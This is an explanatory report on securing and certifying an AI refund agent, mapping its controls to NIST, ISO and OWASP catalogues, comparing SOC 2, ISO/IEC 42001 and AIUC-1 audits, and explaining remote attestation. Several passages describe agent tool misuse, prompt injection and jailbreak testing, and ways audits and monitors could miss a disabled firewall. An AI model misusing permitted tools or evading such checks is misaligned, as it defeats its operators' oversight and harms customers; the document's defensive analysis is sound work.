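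The mappings in the approval row depend on the word "individuals". In NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, AC-5 requires an organisation to identify "duties of individuals requiring separation", and a refund agent is not an individual. The retailer's control still serves the purpose of AC-5, since the agent proposes a large refund and somebody else approves it. Open Security Architecture's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, part of a public library of security designs, links AC-5 to PR.AA-05, the CSF outcome that includes separation of duties. PR.AA-05 doesn't mention individuals, so the retailer's control fits inside it. Another mapper could reasonably call all three cells in that row intersections.

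Of the five controls, the stop switch fits the three documents least well. All three cover the response to security incidents, but the duty manager might stop the agent over foolish refunds that involve no security breach. None of them sets a 60-second limit either.

The CSF has become vaguer about the approved configuration. Its previous version had an outcome specifically for creating and maintaining a baseline configuration. NIST has since folded this into PR.PS-01, as csf.tools' *PR.IP-1* shows, and PR.PS-01 requires only that configuration management practices are "established and applied". CM-2 and CM-6 are more useful to an auditor checking the agent's exact model version, because they cover documented baselines and specific settings.

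Scarfone and colleagues would probably choose another style for a table like this one. They recommend the set relations for documents that are mostly alike, with few intersections, and 8 of these 24 cells are intersections. They also note that the CSF and SP 800-53 are at different levels of abstraction. Their alternative records how one item supports another. An item can be an example of a way to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. This style also has a label for contradictory items, which the five set relations lack. In set terms, a rule to keep logs for a year and a rule to delete customer data after 30 days might "intersect", although the retailer could have trouble obeying both.

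The network control supports PR.IR-01 as an example, since the retailer could protect its network in other ways. But Scarfone and colleagues' conversion table changes every "subset" to "integral part", which would imply that nobody can achieve PR.IR-01 without a two-host allowlist. They warn that a mapping's context can affect its conversion, so a person would need to recheck each row here.

The method covers only rules written in ordinary prose, not individual software settings, which machines can record unambiguously. The table therefore relates the retailer's sentence about its firewall to NIST's sentence about firewalls, but someone still has to test whether the firewall rule is switched on.

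### When an authorised agent misuses a permitted tool

All five controls would pass even if the agent began refunding $150 to anyone who sent an angry email, whatever the retailer's policy. The agent would be using a permitted tool, a valid credential and a permitted host. Each refund would be on a different order and below the approval limit, and the log would be complete.

Tool misuse is a familiar risk, but it is hard to find a general security control that addresses it. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), tool misuse appears in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks that the software security organisation OWASP published in December 2025.

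AC-6 applies to the agent, because it covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as people. But it limits a process to the access it needs, and the agent needs the refund tool. AC-6(9), an addition to AC-6, is a closer match because it requires organisations to log the use of privileged functions, and NIST gives misuse by authorised users, intentional or not, as a reason. But NIST's examples of privileged functions include creating accounts and disabling security controls, so the retailer would have to decide that paying a refund counts. Even then, the log would show that the agent paid $150, but not whether the customer was entitled to it.

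Monitoring has a similar limit. DE.CM-09 and A.8.16 both involve watching systems for signs of trouble, which might catch 400 refunds of $150 in an afternoon, but a single wrong refund would look like a correct one. To prevent it, the retailer needs a rule specific to its business, such as having the order system reject a refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned kettle. A general catalogue of security controls can't be expected to contain that rule. The retailer can cite AC-6 for its list of tools, but not as proof that the agent pays the right refunds.

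CM-7(5) also resembles a limit on an agent's tool list, but it applies to programs that run on the organisation's system. Its text, given in STIGViewer's *Authorized Software — Allow-by-exception*, requires organisations to block all software except an approved list. The refund tool is a request that the agent's machine sends to the order system, so an auditor could find only approved programs on the agent's machine while the order system accepted a fourth kind of request.

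### Catalogues written for agents

The official American controls for AI agents, which a lawmaker or customer might want to cite, are unfinished. In August 2025, NIST (2025) began a project, now called COSIS, to write overlays of SP 800-53 for AI. An overlay selects and adjusts controls from a general catalogue for one kind of system. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. As of 20 October 2026, it listed both only as proposed use cases, and the only overlay outline it offered for download, dated January, was for predictive AI.

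A finished agent overlay would settle much of the improvised mapping in the table above, such as whether AC-5 applies when one of the parties is software. It might not help with the angry emails, because the project focuses on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is further along but still a draft. It applies the CSF to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and countering attacks that use AI. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft, IR 8596, until 30 January 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

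The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched early in 2026, is at an earlier stage. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. NIST asked the public about agent security and published a concept paper on how to identify agents and define their permissions. That paper may lead to a demonstration using existing identity standards, which would be directly relevant to the retailer's credential control. Pillsbury notes that NIST's initiatives aren't binding but its frameworks often influence procurement rules and what supervisors expect of regulated firms.

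Volunteers and private groups have moved faster. OWASP has a stable version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard, with 191 requirements intended to be testable. One of its twelve chapters covers agents, and another covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3, and OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most live systems. A companion wiki gives audit steps and the evidence to collect for every requirement, which is close to the retailer's own format of a setting, a test and a record.

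Requirement C9.4.3 reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." If the retailer's system issues a new credential whenever the old one expires, the 15-minute control fully satisfies this requirement and also specifies the interval, which makes it a superset. None of the 24 pairs in the table is as good a match. But a company that changed its agent's credentials once a year would also satisfy C9.4.3, so although the requirement is easier to test than the CSF's PR.AA-01, it isn't necessarily strict. OWASP warns that its numbering may change and recommends citing the version along with the requirement.

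OWASP leaves governance to other frameworks, so its standard would not replace them. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agent systems, so a rule that referred only to "the OWASP standard" would now be ambiguous.

The Secure Controls Framework is a free catalogue that combines requirements from many sources. Its 2026.2 edition has 1,534 controls in 34 domains, one of which covers AI and autonomous technologies. The control in STIGViewer's *Tool & API Invocation Controls* requires an organisation to authenticate, authorise, validate and monitor every tool call an agent makes, and lists rate limits as one method. A rate limit would have helped the retailer, whose five controls don't limit how fast the agent can pay refunds, but the retailer would still have had to choose the limit itself.

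*The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is another open specification. It applies "zero trust", the principle that no user or machine gets access just because it is inside the network, and sets criteria for giving an agent more autonomy. The retailer could use such criteria to decide when to raise its $200 limit, a decision none of the general standards addresses.

### Can one audit satisfy many frameworks?

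According to an article on DZone, a site for software developers, OSCAL's mapping format makes the work of complying with N frameworks grow with N rather than N², because companies can reuse their evidence. NIST is more careful, saying that an accurate mapping can reduce the cost and time of an assessment by letting an assessor infer results for one framework from results for another. The OSCAL Foundation (2025) gives the example of an organisation that fully meets an SP 800-53 baseline and wants to know how far it also meets PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards.

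The arithmetic behind the N² claim is sound. Mapping ten frameworks directly to each other takes 45 mappings (10 × 9 / 2), while mapping each to one central catalogue takes only ten. But some relations between controls are lost when they are mapped through the catalogue. If A is a subset of the central control and the central control is a subset of B, then A is a subset of B. Overlaps don't carry over in this way. Suppose A covers firewalls and passwords, the central control covers passwords and logs, and B covers logs and staff training. A and B both overlap with the central control but have nothing in common with each other.

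Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* adds a strength score to each of NIST's five relations, which helps a little. In its mapping to SP 800-172, a set of enhanced NIST requirements, one pair is "equal" with a score of 10 and another "intersects" with a score of 3. A reader can tell from the low score not to rely on the second match, but can't tell which part is missing.

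The order in which a company is audited against two frameworks can affect how much evidence it can reuse. *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs ISO 27001:2022*, a comparison by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, had people review all 536 candidate matches between the two, and they rejected 342. On the remaining matches, evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 contributes to 163 of 300 SP 800-53 controls, so a company that began with ISO/IEC 27001 would have to satisfy the other 137 separately. Evidence for SP 800-53 contributes to 79 of the 93 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, so a company that began with SP 800-53 would lack evidence for only 14.

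Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 — SP 800-53 Coverage* estimates that SP 800-53 covers, on average, 84.5% of each clause in the ISO standard. The vendor's similar figure of 84.9% is instead the share of controls (79 of 93) that had at least some relevant evidence. Open Security Architecture rated 78 of 117 clauses as fully covered, but that rating starts at 85%, so a clause with the rating can still have gaps.

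An older appendix to SP 800-53, reproduced in *International Information Security Standards*, discusses PM-10, a control with three parts. An ISO control on defining and allocating responsibilities matches only one of them. A company that saw the two codes side by side might assume that meeting the ISO control was enough and skip the other two parts, and an auditor can fail a company over a gap of that size. NIST marked such incomplete matches with an asterisk. For its current mappings, NIST warns readers not to assume equivalence from the tables alone and adds that the analysis behind them can be subjective.

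The refund agent example leads to much the same conclusion on a small scale. One afternoon of tests would produce useful evidence for all three documents, and the auditor would need to test the firewall only once. But none of the 24 pairs is equal or a superset, so even a perfect result on the retailer's controls would not by itself satisfy any requirement in the table. The auditor would still have to test incoming traffic, review how the retailer issues credentials and check whether anybody reads the logs. Testing once and reusing the evidence is a realistic aim, but one audit can satisfy many frameworks only where the frameworks are nearly the same or somebody has already done the extra work.

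A statute could require every company that runs an agent to comply with SC-7(5) and AC-6, and an auditor could check that each company had an allowlist and a limited set of tools. But that requirement would not specify which hosts belong on the list, how many there should be, or how much money the agent may pay out without approval. Either the statute would have to set those limits for each kind of agent, or each company would set its own and somebody would have to judge whether they were reasonable.

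## What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify

A mapping can show the retailer which published rules its controls resemble, but a bank, an insurer or a business customer will probably want an outside assessment too. SOC 2 provides a report on a company's controls, ISO/IEC 42001 a certificate for how a company manages AI, and AIUC-1 a certificate for a particular agent. An examination under one scheme could leave out everything the other two cover, although people tend to call all three "certifications".

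Suppose that in March one of the retailer's engineers, trying to fix a fault, switches off the firewall rule that limits the refund agent's machine to two hosts and forgets to switch it back on. The agent keeps paying refunds, so nobody notices. Whether an outside examiner who arrives in June finds the disabled rule depends heavily on which scheme the examination follows.

### SOC 2 reports on a company's controls

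SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria that licensed independent accountants use to assess controls over an organisation's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The organisation is usually a supplier, such as a payroll company or cloud host, whose customers can't all send in their own auditors.

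The SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The criteria are broad. CC6.6, for example, requires measures against threats from outside the system's boundary, but the company being audited writes the controls meant to meet it. The company also writes the description of the system that the report covers.

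The accountant then gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Both types of attestation report contain the opinion and the company's description, and a Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and their results, including any failures. Companies normally share these reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

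Whether the accountant would find the open firewall in June depends mostly on how the retailer wrote its description and controls. If the description includes the agent and one control reads "the agent's machine can reach only two hosts", the accountant has to test that control and should find the problem. If the control instead reads "the infrastructure team reviews firewall rules every quarter", the accountant would ask for the review records, find a signature for each quarter and pass the control, even if the person who signed had missed the open rule. A control requiring approval for every change might not help much either. If the retailer made 400 changes to its systems during the period and the accountant checked 25 at random, the chance of picking the March change would be 25/400, or about 6%.

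The firewall could also fall outside the report. If the retailer had bought its agent from a supplier and ran it on its own machines, the supplier's SOC 2 report would cover only the supplier's systems. Such reports usually list the controls that customers have to operate themselves, and a firewall around the customer's own machine belongs on that list, but a busy retailer might not read it. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar problem because they had different understandings of how the test environment would run.

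Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2's scope doesn't include risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. Accountants do assess AI systems in other engagements. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* describes firms that present the results in the format of SOC reports, and reports that the accounting firm EY has been working on attestation services for the whole life cycle of an AI system. The retailer could therefore ask an accountant to report on its five controls as written. The accountant would have to try some outside addresses from the agent's machine, because one of the controls includes that test. But a buyer would have to judge whether those five were the right controls, since the retailer chose them.

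The AICPA is revising SOC 2. In late October 2026 it published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria, which accountants apply to a company's controls. The public can comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported on 17 November that the AICPA also wants to update the criteria for describing a company's system. Accountants still use the existing criteria.

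The changes to the description could matter more for agents than the changes to the controls. If a company had to list its agents and what each one can reach, the accountant would have a specific statement to check against the firewall. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* covers another set of proposals, which would revise the general standards for attestation work. The AICPA's standards board was still discussing comments on those proposals in August.

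### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which a company decides how to use AI, considers who might be harmed by it and corrects its mistakes. The certificate covers this management system, "not a model, not a product", according to Nexurion, a website about compliance frameworks.

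Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives. The company declares which controls apply to it in a Statement of Applicability and must justify leaving any out. It then runs the system for long enough to produce records, and an accredited certification body samples them. ISO doesn't certify companies itself, but a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for these audits. According to iTeh's summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, the rules cover initial certification, later surveillance audits, audit length, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate.

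An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The buyer receives a page or two giving the company's name and the scope of its management system. Unlike a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the certificate doesn't list tests and their results, although a company may agree to share its Statement of Applicability.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would almost certainly miss the open firewall, because Annex A has controls on subjects such as data, impact assessments and event logs, but none on network rules. The auditor might ask how the retailer approves new agents and check a few agents' paperwork against that procedure. Even if the sample included the refund agent, its approval would date from before March and would look fine. The accounting firm Sensiba correctly says that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, though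 Sensiba has a reason to point this out because it also sells AIUC-1 audits.

ISO/IEC 42001 is better suited to addressing some of the causes of an open firewall than to finding one. One control in Annex A requires a company to allocate responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, its partners and its customers. If an auditor had asked Anthropic and Irregular which of them checked the internet connection before each test, their answers might have exposed the misunderstanding. Clearly assigning responsibility for testing the firewall could prevent the same mistake on many machines. This works only if whoever is responsible runs the test, which an ISO auditor who sees only the paperwork can't confirm.

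The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, publishes a more detailed catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 18 domains and separate guidance for different kinds of company. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) addresses companies that build applications on models, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* gives procedures for auditing companies that use AI services. The retailer arguably belongs in both groups, because it built its own agent around a model it pays somebody else to run.

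The matrix builds on the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud computing, in which one control requires companies to allow only the network connections they can justify and to review those settings at least once a year. An auditor checking an equivalent control would probably look at the firewall. But a company can join the lower level of STAR for AI, the public registry that goes with the matrix, by assessing itself. Only the higher level requires third-party certification, so a buyer who finds a supplier in the registry needs to check which level it has.

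### AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Published counts of its requirements differ because AIUC keeps updating it. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 for the January 2026 version, and Zeltser gives "50+". AIUC attached the 15 July 2026 release to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. That release numbers 53 requirements, but two are retired, leaving 51 in force. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Those on society concern misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

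Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls as "shoulds" and "mays". The "mays" are supplemental, so a company can choose whether to include them. Some whole requirements are optional too. For the refund agent, the line between the two falls in some surprising places:

| Retailer's control | AIUC-1 requirement | Listed as a "should" | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two hosts reachable | B006 | Restricting the agent to approved services | A sandbox with network restrictions |
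| Credentials expire after 15 minutes | A003, A008, B008 | Storing credentials securely; changing those behind long-lived connections | Permissions that last only for one subtask |
| A person approves refunds above $200 | D003 | Rate limits and transaction caps | Human approval for sensitive actions |
| Unalterable log of every tool call | E015 | Keeping logs, with limits on who can access them | Logs that reveal tampering |
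| Stop within 60 seconds | E001, C009 | A plan for security breaches, with the ability to freeze the system as an example | A way for users to pause or stop the agent |

A company could therefore earn the certificate for an agent that has no sandbox and never needs human approval. That seems lenient for an agent that handles money, but the same list of requirements also has to suit agents that never run code or take risky actions.

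AIUC-1 is stricter than the retailer's controls in one respect, because it calls for transaction caps and the retailer doesn't limit total refunds. Without that limit, someone with a fresh credential could take $18,000 in 15 minutes. An AIUC-1 audit would probably have exposed the gap, but the standard doesn't specify an amount, so even a cap of $1 million an hour would count.

AIUC's submission uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The company would show how it authorises and validates tools, what transaction limits it sets and what its tool-call records contain. Human approval appears only "where selected as a supplemental control". A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. The report would record the criteria for passing, any problems found and the remaining risk. The institution that uses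 the agent decides whether to accept that risk.

### How AIUC tests an agent

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the AIUC-1 certification process, which takes most companies four to eight weeks. Schellman is a cybersecurity audit firm and the first auditor AIUC authorised. The applicant first chooses which agents to certify. AIUC's staff then review its policies, documents and technical safeguards for gaps and help close them. Next, AIUC runs the technical tests. The accredited auditor then evaluates the evidence and decides whether the agents conform to the standard. Finally, AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

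The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least quarterly. Five requirements call for outside testers to check every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's scope, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), unsafe tool calls, and any other risks the company has identified. A sixth covers adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers and might try prompt injection, jailbreaks (wording designed to make a model drop its safeguards) or simulated malicious tool calls.

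Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the notes to a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a representative of Schellman, mentions thousands of these simulated attacks. According to AgentCertified, a website about certifying agents, an agent must undergo more than 5,000 before AIUC will insure it. If an agent withstood 5,000 independent attacks, the tester could be 95% confident that attacks of the same kind succeed less than 0.06% of the time, since 0.9994 to the power of 5,000 is roughly 0.05.

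Real attackers don't pick their attacks at random from AIUC's collection. A fraudster who finds one sentence that works will use it repeatedly. The simulated attacks are probably not independent either, because many are likely variations on the same trick. The 0.06% is best read as applying to known kinds of attack on the version AIUC tested.

The podcast notes also oversimplify when they say that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". Somebody has to decide how many failures are acceptable and how serious each one is, and an agent that resists an attack one day may fail against the same wording the next. The buyer should look for those decisions in the audit report, which runs to about 100 pages.

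AIUC-1 is the most likely of the three schemes to reveal the open firewall, but it could still miss it. B006 calls for the retailer to restrict its agent to approved services and to raise an alert when the agent tries to reach any others. If the auditor asked for the firewall rules in June, the problem would be obvious. But AIUC's examples of acceptable restrictions include dividing up the network and having each service decide which requests to accept, so the retailer could instead show the auditor the order system's permissions, which have no faults.

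The simulated attacks might not reveal the open firewall rule. They reach the refund agent as customers' messages, and none of the agent's three tools can open a web page, so a tester could send 5,000 hostile complaints without testing the firewall. The rule would matter only if an attacker found a way to run code on the agent's machine, and then the retailer would badly need it closed. If the agent instead wrote and ran its own programs, as the models in the summer's hacking tests did, an attacker could tell it to contact an outside address, and a test that included this attack would quickly find the open connection.

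Under another requirement, E004, the company must decide which changes need formal approval. AIUC's examples include adding or removing guardrails, so switching off a firewall rule could reasonably count. But an auditor reviewing the approvals will find only submitted changes, and so would miss the one the engineer made in March without submitting it.

### The certified companies and the AICPA partnership

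KPMG was the first Big Four accounting firm to hold an AIUC-1 certificate, and it names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced its certificate in May after an audit by Schellman, and was the first AI platform for audit and advisory to be certified. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that the accounting software company BlackLine followed on 18 November. BlackLine says it is the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". These categories are narrow enough that many other firms could also be first in theirs.

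More auditors have joined the scheme. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November, and BSI, the British standards body, advertises the scheme to its clients in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. On 30 June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said it was adding AIUC-1 to its STAR registry so that buyers could identify certified suppliers.

On 19 October, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined.

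SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other quite well. A SOC 2 accountant can examine who is allowed to change the retailer's firewall, and AIUC can examine what the agent does when a customer tries to trick it. "Comprehensive" is still a strong word for the combination. Unless the retailer had written a specific control about outgoing connections, both examinations could end without anyone testing whether the agent's machine can reach an outside address. Both could therefore miss the open firewall, for unrelated reasons.

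The partnership with the AICPA considerably improves AIUC's standing, because accountants have professional rules on independence and many large buyers already ask their suppliers for SOC 2 reports. How far the partnership resolves critics' concerns about AIUC depends on whether the AICPA also takes over some roles that AIUC has kept for itself.

### AIUC's many roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most important question about AIUC-1 and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. A strict test could leave AIUC with one fewer certificate to issue and one fewer insurance customer.

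According to Schellman, AIUC also helps companies fix their gaps before it tests them. The international rules for certifying management systems forbid a certification body from advising a client on the system it certifies, because it might end up approving its own advice. Those rules don't apply to AIUC-1, and the separate auditor provides some protection. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, not as a consultant. But the auditor mainly reviews evidence, including the results of AIUC's tests of an agent that AIUC had helped improve.

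AIUC also approves the auditors. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier answers to an accreditation body that charges fees but doesn't own the standard or sell insurance tied to it. AIUC does both, so it has more to gain from a popular standard, and an auditor who failed half of its applicants would hurt AIUC's business. AIUC could withdraw its approval from a lax auditor, but nothing in this arrangement prevents it from dropping a strict one. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 is therefore a "standard" on AIUC's own authority.

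Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agents, tools and data flows to include in the certification. AIUC does have a definition, which it urged the Financial Stability Board in July to adopt. Schellman says companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, but a company that wanted an easy certificate could do the opposite. The retailer could certify a chatbot that gives shop opening hours, put the certificate on its website and leave the refund agent out. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be suspicious if the answer is just "the agent".

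The vendor also chooses its auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. SOC 2 has the same problem, and Zeltser thinks promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened its credibility. His closest comparison for AIUC is the credit rating business, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. This arrangement helped push ratings too high in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

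AIUC runs the technical tests itself, which may reduce this pressure because a vendor can't shop around for a more lenient tester. It can only look for an auditor who reads the documents less carefully. Large buyers also have some influence. KPMG says more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies belong to the consortium that helps shape the standard, and people who buy agents have good reasons to want hard tests. But the consortium now also includes KPMG, which holds a certificate, so its members' interests are mixed.

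In its submission, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can itself create false confidence. It also says that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that the buyer has configured and controlled a specific use properly. By that reasoning, if the retailer bought a certified refund agent and ran it behind its own firewall, someone would still have to check the firewall.

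### Does bearing the losses keep AIUC honest?

AIUC's founders argue that their company differs from credit rating agencies because it insures the agents it certifies. The rating agencies didn't have to pay when bonds they had rated highly collapsed, whereas AIUC bears the losses directly if it passes a dangerous agent. According to the podcast notes, this gives the tester "skin in the game", and the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London.

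Insurers that pay for accidents have a reason to support safety testing. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, to reduce the fire losses they had to cover. How far this reasoning applies to AIUC depends on a few numbers.

Suppose AIUC discovers a flaw that the vendor refuses to fix. Turning the vendor away makes financial sense for AIUC if

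p × L × s > F,

where p is the extra chance of a claim each year because of the flaw, L is the size of the claim, s is the share of it that AIUC pays itself, and F is the yearly income that AIUC would lose. Say the flaw adds a 4% chance of a $5 million claim, and the vendor is worth $100,000 a year. If AIUC pays the whole claim, the flaw costs it $200,000 a year on average, so it should refuse the certificate. If AIUC pays a tenth, the flaw costs it only $20,000, and it does better by looking the other way.

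The share of each claim that AIUC pays itself is therefore crucial, and Lloyd's is a reason to doubt that it is large. Lloyd's is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, take on insurance risks. A company that arranges policies there may pay little or nothing towards a claim, because the syndicates pay it. AIUC couldn't cover the largest losses alone in any case. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million, on the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. One such claim would be five times what AIUC raised, so either someone else would pay most of it or the policy would have a much lower limit.

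AIUC would still suffer indirectly, because syndicates that lost money on certified agents would raise their prices or stop offering cover, and AIUC's insurance business could collapse. That gives AIUC a real incentive to keep its tests strict, and the rating agencies had nothing quite like it. But the incentive works slowly, because AIUC collects certification fees this year, while it may take five years for a rare disaster to show that the tests were too easy.

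The reply also applies only to agents that have insurance. A vendor can use its certificate to win customers without buying a policy. If its agent then failed, AIUC would lose some reputation but no money. Even with a policy, the insurer pays only for covered losses. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups to job seekers, says AIUC covers losses from hallucinations, leaked data, intellectual property problems, harmful or defamatory outputs, and faulty tool actions, which would include many wrong refunds. But policies have limits and exclusions, and Neely suggests that directors ask what theirs leave out. If the refund agent sends a customer's address to a stranger and the customer never finds out, nobody makes a claim and the insurer loses no money.

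Insurers can also make money from risky customers by charging them more. According to the newsletter, safer systems get better terms, and the riskiest must fix their problems before AIUC will insure them. This encourages vendors to improve, but the certificate doesn't include the price of the policy, so two vendors could show the same certificate even if one paid three times as much for its insurance. The premium might be more informative than the certificate, and a buyer could reasonably ask for it.

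AIUC will seldom face the formula's choice between being strict and keeping a customer, because most vendors would rather repair a flaw than lose the certificate, and a repair costs AIUC very little. The conflict becomes serious when a repair is expensive for the vendor, such as when it would have to rebuild its product to add a sandbox, which AIUC-1 currently treats as optional.

The insurance is therefore only a partial answer, because it gives AIUC a reason to look for expensive, insurable failures but does little to settle who should approve the auditors or choose the scope. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that any assurance framework should be transparent about its assessors' independence and conflicts of interest. It could start to meet that standard, and strengthen its case, by publishing the share of each loss it keeps, the number of certified agents covered by policies, and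 the number of applicants that fail.

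## Cryptographic proof of the configuration that is running

After the retailer's engineer switched off the firewall rule in March, an examination under any of the three schemes could have ended in June without anyone noticing the change. Remote attestation could expose some changes of this kind within seconds. The machine running the firewall produces a signed statement of what it has loaded, which an outsider can check remotely.

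The proof has to start in the processor, because ordinary software can't reliably prove which configuration is running. An administrator who can change a firewall can usually also make the program that reports on it always show the approved settings. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, points out that software-only defences share this weakness, because anyone who controls a deeper layer of the computer can bypass them.

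### Five steps from a settings file to a proof

The retailer's firewall is outside the agent's machine, so a proof about that machine alone would not cover the firewall. Suppose the retailer runs the firewall on a separate small virtual machine, a gateway that carries all the agent's traffic. The gateway's settings file allows "model-server" and "order-system" and blocks everything else.

1. Hash the file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop changes that to ef537f25. No published method finds two files with the same SHA-256 hash.
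2. Sign the hash. The head of infrastructure, who owns the network control, signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of that key approved this exact file. The signature doesn't show that any machine uses it.
3. Measure the software. The gateway runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including from the operator's own administrators. As the gateway starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads, and this hash is the measurement. The loaded software then hashes the settings file and passes the result to the hardware.
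4. Answer a challenge. The verifier, who might be an auditor, sends the gateway a fresh random number. The hardware signs a message that combines this number with the measurement and the file's hash, using a key that should never leave the chip.
5. Compare the answer with the approved values. The verifier checks that the chip maker has certified the key, that the signature is valid, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that both hashes match.

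In symbols, the gateway's answer is

E = Signₖ(m, h, n),

where k is the chip's key, m the measurement, h the hash of the settings file and n the random number. The measurement protects the file's hash as well. If somebody replaced the gateway's program with one that always reported the approved h, the program itself would have a different hash, so m would change.

Now suppose the engineer replaces "order-system" in the file with "backup-server" and restarts the gateway. With invented values, the check would go like this:

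| Item | Verifier expects | Gateway's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the chip's key | From the chip maker | From the chip maker | Pass |
| Random number | 8821… | 8821… | Pass |
| Gateway software | 5ac0… | 5ac0… | Pass |
| Settings file | 4b1d… | e07a… | Fail |

One changed host is enough to fail the check, but the failure doesn't show what changed. Opening the firewall to the whole internet and adding a stray space would both produce an unfamiliar hash. The verifier needs both versions of the file to tell these cases apart, and the retailer needs a fixed way of writing the file so that harmless differences don't cause the check to fail.

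A failed check is also useful only if it triggers a response. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one solution, the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs. It keeps a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) encrypted until the receiving machine has answered a single-use challenge. If anything fails to match, the system withholds the decryption key. The retailer could similarly issue the agent a new credential only after the gateway passes its check. An agent behind a changed gateway would then stop working within 15 minutes. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, a specification for how agents establish trust in each other, also requires every enforcement check to deny access on failure. The drawback is that a typing error in the settings file could stop all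 refunds.

The measurement would have revealed the engineer's change in March if the engineer had edited the file and restarted the gateway. If the engineer had typed a command that switched off the rule in the running firewall, the file and the measurement could both have stayed the same. The retailer could close that gap by building a gateway that nobody can log in to, so that the only way to change a rule is to load a new file. An auditor should still try to reach some outside addresses, because that test would expose the missing rule however the engineer had removed it.

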